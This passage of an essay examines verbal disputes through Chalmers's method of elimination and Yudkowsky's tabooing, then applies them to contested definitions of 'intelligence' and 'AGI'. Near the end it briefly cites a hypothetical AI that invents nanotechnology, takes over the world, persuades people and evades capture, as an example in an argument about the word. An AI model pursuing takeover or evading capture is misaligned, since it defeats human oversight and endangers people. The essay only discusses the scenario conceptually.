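Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?", called the subscript gambit, which is similar to using "alberzle" and "bargulum". Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They ban "freedom", call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and look for a disagreement about those. They might disagree over whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer question than their original one. If they agree about everything that matters about both abilities, they were arguing only about the word.

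Yudkowsky published his account of tabooing three years before *Verbal Disputes* appeared, but Chalmers had already applied the method of elimination in a 2005 conference talk on physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical. Chalmers also says that people often use the method without naming it.

### Is Pluto a planet?

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" so that a planet must clear its orbital neighbourhood, which means being much larger than anything else in its orbit. Astronomers knew of several objects like Pluto and worried they would find dozens more. In a dialogue by Kocurek, Yahya says Pluto is a planet. Nadia replies that it fails the new condition. Yahya says he doesn't care and that it is still a planet to him.

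In the method of elimination, the two sides stop using the word "planet" and see whether they still disagree about anything. They agree about Pluto's mass, shape and orbit, and that it has not cleared its neighbourhood. They may still disagree about whether astronomers should use terms in whatever way is most useful to science or respect tradition. Settling those questions could settle the argument. If tradition wins, for example, Pluto becomes a planet again without any change in Pluto itself. But Chalmers does not count these questions as part of the argument, because they affect the answer only by determining how "planet" is used.

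So the dispute is verbal, but whether "planet" should cover Pluto, given how scientists and everyone else use the word, is still a real question. Chalmers places it in what Charles Peirce called the ethics of terminology. Yudkowsky's remark that people were arguing about how the central unit "ought to be wired up" can sensibly be read as referring to the same question.

Kocurek's test does not require finding other words. Both people adopt Nadia's meaning, then both adopt Yahya's, and we see whether they still disagree. If they use "planet" as Nadia does, both will deny that Pluto is one, and if they use it as Yahya does, both will accept that it is, so the dispute is wholly verbal. If Yahya also believed, wrongly, that Pluto had cleared its neighbourhood, the dispute would be only partly verbal, because they would agree if both used his looser meaning but would still disagree about Pluto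 itself if both used hers.

Someone might accept all this and still want to know whether Pluto is really a planet. The same leftover question troubled the worker with the palladium egg, and Chalmers has about as little sympathy for it as Yudkowsky does. He cannot see what could depend on the answer apart from facts about usage, and he thinks valuing the answer for its own sake would be fetishistic.

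### Running out of words

The exception in the third step matters most for moral disputes. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, disagree about whether an act is right. If they ban "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If they ban every moral word, they may agree on everything they can still say about the act and be unable to state their disagreement. Judged by the method alone, their dispute would look verbal, but Chalmers thinks they have only run out of words for a real disagreement. He calls this a bedrock dispute and thinks such disputes are rare. They can arise over words like "ought" and "conscious", but not over "car".

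Tabooing has no such stopping point, and this affects the tree example. Yudkowsky replaces "auditory experience" with a form of sensory processing in the brain that takes a series of mixed frequencies as input. Chalmers would not accept this as a full replacement, because he thinks two people could agree about everything that happens in a mouse's brain and still disagree about whether the mouse experiences anything. He reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view, that no real question about consciousness is left once science has settled what the brain does. Neither method can settle this disagreement, because it is about whether banning the word leaves anything out. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against people who reject bedrock.

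### When the word matters

The strongest objection to dismissing disputes over words as a waste of time is that a lot can depend on a word. Kocurek's example is New York, which charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches and lists burritos as sandwiches in its tax bulletin. Two people arguing over whether a burrito is a sandwich may know exactly what goes into a burrito, and know that they use "sandwich" differently. Their dispute is wholly verbal, but it is also important if they are legislators revising the tax. Tabooing "sandwich" would help them ask directly whether to tax burritos, but a shopkeeper couldn't use it to work out what the present rule requires, because the rule contains the word.

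Chalmers makes the same point about laws on murder and marriage and about contracts. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, a community that decides to call an act "torture" may come to see it very differently. Chalmers calls such disputes verbal, but he reserves "merely verbal" for disputes where nothing important depends on the word.

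Legal cases also give dictionaries more of a role than Yudkowsky allows. In *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, he lists pulling out a dictionary in "any argument ever" as a mistake. But Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 tax case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the tomato was a vegetable. To a botanist it is a fruit, but the court held that the words of a law should be read in their everyday sense. Under that rule, a dictionary's record of ordinary usage is evidence on the point in dispute.

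In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) say that similar disputes are common outside the law. For example, two cooks might agree about how a chili tastes, but one calls it spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They are arguing about how hot a dish must be to count as spicy, and they care because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy tend to stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people argue over how they should use a word by using it in competing ways. The disagreement is real because the kitchen cannot adopt both standards.

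This offers another explanation of why people keep arguing after they understand each other. Albert and Barry seem to be under an illusion, since before they started arguing, they would have let a coin flip decide the definition. The cooks have a practical reason to keep arguing. Offering each side a new word is a fair way to distinguish the two cases, because a cook who wants the pot left alone has a reason to refuse that people who only want to describe the forest lack.

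A dispute about words can also have stakes and still involve the illusion that words carry meaning in themselves. *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) acknowledges that many people in such disputes might strongly resist the idea that they are arguing about language. We would expect this resistance if meanings feel like properties of words. People would keep arguing because of the stakes, and the feeling would stop them from seeing that the argument was about language.

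Yudkowsky concedes much of this elsewhere in the series. Someone who calls atheism a religion may be trying to show that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism causes violence as religions do, and no dictionary can settle either claim. He also says that coining two words would have been a mistake in the fight to have black and white people counted alike as "people", because the point was to refuse a moral distinction. He recommends new words only when nothing else is at stake.

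Yudkowsky even holds that definitions can be wrong. During the quarrel, Barry insists that he can define a word any way he likes as long as he uses it consistently, and Albert tells the time traveller the same thing. The last item in *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong* rejects this, because people draw inferences from the groups that words pick out. Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If neither trait makes the other more likely, and such people have nothing else in common, the word doesn't help anyone predict anything. He also says that anyone who puts dolphins on a list of fish should admit to a mistake.

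That last verdict is too quick. Ishmael and Linnaeus agree about the whale's lungs and blood, and each has a use for his own grouping. A biologist who classes whales as mammals can predict a good deal about the anatomy of a species that nobody has dissected. A whaler may learn more from grouping whales with all the other finned animals in the sea. Yudkowsky's factory worker also sorts objects by what the factory needs, so by Yudkowsky's own standard a definition is wrong only for some purpose. Once people agree on a purpose, though, which definition serves it better can be a question of fact, and they are right to argue about it as one. Albert and Barry have no such purpose, and neither definition would help them predict anything new about the forest.

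## Disputes over "intelligence" and "AGI"

People who argue over whether a machine is intelligent usually want to know what it will be able to do or how to treat it. *Feel the Meaning* doesn't discuss "intelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so applying its argument to them goes beyond what Yudkowsky wrote there. But in his work on AI he has had to define "intelligence" several times, and he has used more than one definition.

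### Yudkowsky's accounts of intelligence

In *Optimization* (2008), which he posted seven months after the piece on words, Yudkowsky starts with a Toyota Corolla. Nearly every other arrangement of its atoms would fail to be a car at all, so its designers hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. He measures the power of such a process by counting the possible outcomes that it would rank at least as high as the one it achieved:

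```
power in bits = log2(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)
```

If 8 of 1,024 possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power is log₂(128), or 7 bits. A process with 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million. The figure depends on the process's preference ordering and on how one counts the outcomes, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate it exactly outside small, formal problems.

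Yudkowsky measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources the process uses. This is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though nobody can yet build a butterfly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds range across domains, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

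Readers of Overcoming Bias disliked the division by resources. One compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader using a thousandth of the resources. English speakers would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but the formula seems to favour the phone. The economist Robin Hanson thought it better to study how a system's output on each task changes with each of its inputs, and added that it would still be hard to say which inputs count as its "intelligence". Yudkowsky replied that economists can use market prices, whereas an AI has to work out what a hypothesis or a drug design is worth.

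In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) criticizes a simpler version of this definition, which treats intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide variety of domains. He objects that, by this standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yudkowsky's formula allows a partial answer, because it takes resources into account and Stalin had a whole state to work with. But someone then has to decide how to count a state as a resource, which is Hanson's difficulty again.

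These are fair objections to the formula as an account of what English speakers mean by "intelligence". They matter less for Yudkowsky's use of it, because he treats the definition as provisional. He wrote in 2013 that if early scientists asked why fire is hot, it would be presumptuous to define fire as the release of phlogiston before investigating it. They should instead point to the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks. Similarly, he describes intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity from lights in the sky. Putnam explains "water" in much the same way, by pointing to a glass of it. Pointing lets people discover later that they were wrong about what they pointed at.

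Yudkowsky also objects when someone draws a conclusion about the world from a definition. His example is Mahoney's definition, on which an isolated system improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) increases. This growth is provably at most logarithmic in time. But the proof puts no limit on a program that rewrites its own code for a week and then designs molecular machinery, unless building such things requires an increase in Kolmogorov complexity, which Yudkowsky thinks is plainly false.

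He made a similar point in a debate with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. By Yudkowsky's account, Lanier argued that calling computers "intelligent" would encourage people to act more mechanically, and that AI was therefore impossible. Yudkowsky asked whether a program would still be unintelligent if its descendants flew to Alpha Centauri and started building a shell around the star. Lanier's conclusion does not follow from his first claim, which is about how people should talk and could be true whatever programs can do.

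In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides intelligence into prediction and steering. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares the word "intelligence" to "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Prediction can be scored objectively by the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which rewards honest forecasts. If the score were the probability itself, a forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely would do best by announcing 100%, which earns 0.8 points on average compared with 0.68 for honesty. No such standard exists for choosing where to steer, because two equally skilled generals can want opposite outcomes.

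The supplement lets anyone define intelligence differently elsewhere ("Words are just words"), but asks readers to think "artificial prediction and steering" when the book mentions artificial intelligence. This is tabooing in practice, and it also changes what counts as intelligence. The supplement says that the chess program Stockfish steers within chess, whereas the 2013 definition made range across domains part of intelligence. Yudkowsky can change his definition to suit his purpose without contradicting himself, but the claims that rest on it have to change too. Agreeing that Stockfish steers within chess doesn't commit a reader to any claim about machines that could steer everything else.

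### What people mean by "AGI"

The word "general" originally distinguished AGI from programs that did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky described AGI as the emerging term for "real" AI and identified generality as the feature missing from existing programs. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun's history of the term, the researcher Ben Goertzel required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control besides generality.

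*General intelligence*, an article on the website Arbital, warns against treating "AGI" as another name for human-level AI. Humans have specialized built-in abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other, so a mind without them might learn a far wider range of things than a chimpanzee can and still be less capable than a person.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and a former member of OpenAI's board, collected several current definitions in a 2026 essay. Four of them imply quite different tests:

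| Source of the definition | What counts as AGI | What one would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Whether they do most paid work better than people, with little supervision |
| Google DeepMind | AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | How they compare with people across a wide range of mental tasks |
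| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | A system that can show every cognitive capability humans have | Whether any human mental ability is missing |
| François Chollet, AI researcher | A system that efficiently learns skills outside its training data | How much practice it needs on unfamiliar kinds of task |

A system that lacked a single human ability would fail Hassabis's test but might still pass the one from his own company, DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers also grade AGI by level. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled humans on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one matches the 90th, and a "superintelligent" one beats everybody. Todd thinks the comparison with skilled people matters because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random.

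Two proposals from February 2026 would replace the term "AGI". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are general and propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, coins "AjoGI" for expert-level competence that is uneven across tasks, judged by what a system does rather than what it "is".

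Toner explains that the differences between definitions have begun to matter because AI became very good at some things while it stayed poor at others. If it had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a single system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Current models are like the palladium egg in Yudkowsky's factory, and people who know all the test results can still feel that they don't know whether a model is really AGI.

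### Who says it has arrived

The economist Tyler Cowen judged in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI. The novelist Robin Sloan declared in *Winter Garden* that AGI was here and that nobody would ever know exactly when it had come (quoted in Willison, 7 January 2026). Sloan advises reading the term plainly. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo were each trained for a particular purpose, while language models turned out to be good for a great many. A forum post called *AGI is Here* describes the current models as "minimum viable AGI" and says they can't make a peanut butter sandwich because of the software around them.

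DeepMind's researchers appear to disagree with Sloan that AGI has arrived. Todd reports that even the 2025 update of their paper rates existing systems as only "emerging" AGI, a grade below "competent", and that Hassabis still spoke of AGI as something in the future in early 2026. But Sloan never claimed that language models match the median skilled professional, and DeepMind's researchers can accept that the models have many uses. Toner thinks that the first ChatGPT, in November 2022, was general in a meaningful way, although it fell below human level in most respects. If so, AGI on Sloan's plain reading may have arrived three years before he announced it.

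A third group has given up on the term "AGI". Toner wants people to stop using it because three people can believe they are discussing the same thing when one means o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious copy of the human mind. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, observes that people now routinely call the term ill-specified and then say when they expect AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday that she dislikes the term partly because it is so ill-defined, but also because it implies that humans have something like general intelligence. A better definition would answer her first complaint but not her second, which is about human beings.

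### One model, two verdicts

Clara and David have read the same test results for a hypothetical language model called Juniper. A research group gave Juniper tasks from the group's own work and graded the answers against the standard it expects of its employees. Juniper did much of each task well but never fully met the standard. In a second test, Juniper controlled a simulated humanoid robot and succeeded in most attempts. Clara says Juniper is AGI, and David says it isn't.

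If "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level" are banned, Clara says that a single model can do a fair amount of research work and also operate a body. David says that no employer could give it an employee's job and stop checking the results. Each accepts the other's claim. They have reached the same point as Albert and Barry when one says "vibrations" and the other says "experiences".

Clara and David may still make different predictions. Clara may expect some model to meet the research group's standard on most of the tasks within two years, while David doesn't expect it for at least ten. That is a real disagreement they could bet on, but by Chalmers's criterion it is not part of their dispute about Juniper, because David could lose the bet and still consistently deny that Juniper was AGI.

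Part of the dispute could be about what produces the two scores. Clara may believe that Juniper draws on one broad ability for both, while David believes that it picked up thousands of separate skills from its training data. If Juniper learned quickly on tasks unlike those it had trained on, David might change his mind about Juniper itself. In that case the dispute was partly factual from the start, and Chollet's definition suggests roughly the right experiment.

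Clara and David may also want different policies. Clara would have governments impose strict rules on any system with so many uses, while David would wait until such systems replace workers. If both expect people to take AGI more seriously than ordinary software, each has a reason to insist on their own definition, much as the cooks did with "spicy". They can't learn from test scores which policy to prefer, though they might learn how much time they have to choose one.

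A forecast can avoid the word from the start. Toner recommends naming concrete milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Clara and David can each predict when these will happen without agreeing on what Juniper is.

Even "fully automated" is ambiguous, since machines might be able to do all the research years before people let them. Sloan sees the same problem in definitions of AGI, many of which depend on the words "valuable", "work" and "human", which also have competing definitions. For more dramatic changes, Toner suggests signs that would be hard to misread, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

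### When a contract contains the word

Two companies cannot simply ban a word that their contract uses. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* cites reports that leaked documents showed OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified such a declaration. Under terms like these, lawyers who agreed about every benchmark could still have a dispute purely about the meaning of "AGI", with a great deal of money at stake.

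Keep the Future Human finds the $100 billion definition mercenary. The definition would be a poor guide to what researchers mean by AGI, because a narrow product could meet it by selling well enough, while a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away would fail. But a contract needs a test that both sides can check, and accountants can check this one. It is a mistake to object that $100 billion is not what AGI really means, because the definition is a term of the deal and not a theory of intelligence.

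Definitions can reflect values even when they aren't part of a contract. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that definitions of AGI reflect a range of incompatible values and assumptions. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work", for instance, gives little weight to caring for a relative, which is mostly unpaid. A laboratory that adopts the definition as its goal has therefore decided something about what to build. People who object to that decision have a real complaint, even if they phrase it as a claim about what AGI is.

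### Whether "intelligence" names a real cluster

Yudkowsky considers a category good if some of its members' features help to predict the rest. *General intelligence* argues that "intelligence" meets this standard. Humans learn far more kinds of thing than chimpanzees do, including many that evolution never prepared them for, and a species that can land probes on Mars can also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The article suggests that a smith's work and a ship captain's would seem unrelated to an ancient Greek. Someone who knew about the brain would see that both jobs involve controlling movement and correcting errors as they happen, and would be less surprised that humans are better than other primates at both.

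This argument doesn't depend on IQ, because the article distinguishes the differences between humans and chimpanzees from the differences among humans. Similarly, someone building the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not which pigeons fly best. The argument also doesn't require humans to be perfectly general. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that humans are specialised, but humans could still be much more general than any other animal.

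If abilities share underlying parts, definitions that separate those abilities will mislead. The article describes someone who hopes to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. This is like asking for a system that can drive blue cars but not red ones, because the skills are nearly the same. But the article acknowledges that specialised methods can solve some tasks, as they did with Go, contrary to serious predictions. How close two abilities are has to be examined for each pair, and can't be inferred from the word "intelligence".

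The case against a single cluster relies on the differences between machines and people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects a linear scale of intelligence for AI. It argues that a foolish error does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high IQ test score does not show broad abilities. AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* separates the ability to learn from the ability to do. People call children intelligent for how they learn and adults for what they can do, and an expert with a certain kind of amnesia can keep old skills while learning nothing new. OpenAI's definition of AGI is about doing, while Chollet's is about learning. Healthy people usually have both abilities, so people have used one word for both, but a machine could have much more of one than the other.

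*The Futility of Intelligence* goes further and suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from sentences to see whether they lose anything. In one example, an AI takes over the world because its superhuman intelligence lets it invent nanotechnology. Without the word, the AI invents nanotechnology and takes over. The shorter version is just as alarming and explains just as little. But it omits the suggestion that the same ability would help the AI do other things, such as persuade people or evade capture. That suggestion is worth keeping only if an AI with one of these abilities tends to have the others.

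The uneven progress that Toner describes is evidence against a single cluster of abilities, because it makes success at one kind of task a poor guide to success at another. But Sloan points out that language models turned out to be good for far more than their original purpose. One would expect this if very different tasks share some of their parts. Researchers could measure how strongly the abilities are correlated by comparing many models across many kinds of work, without first agreeing on which models are intelligent.
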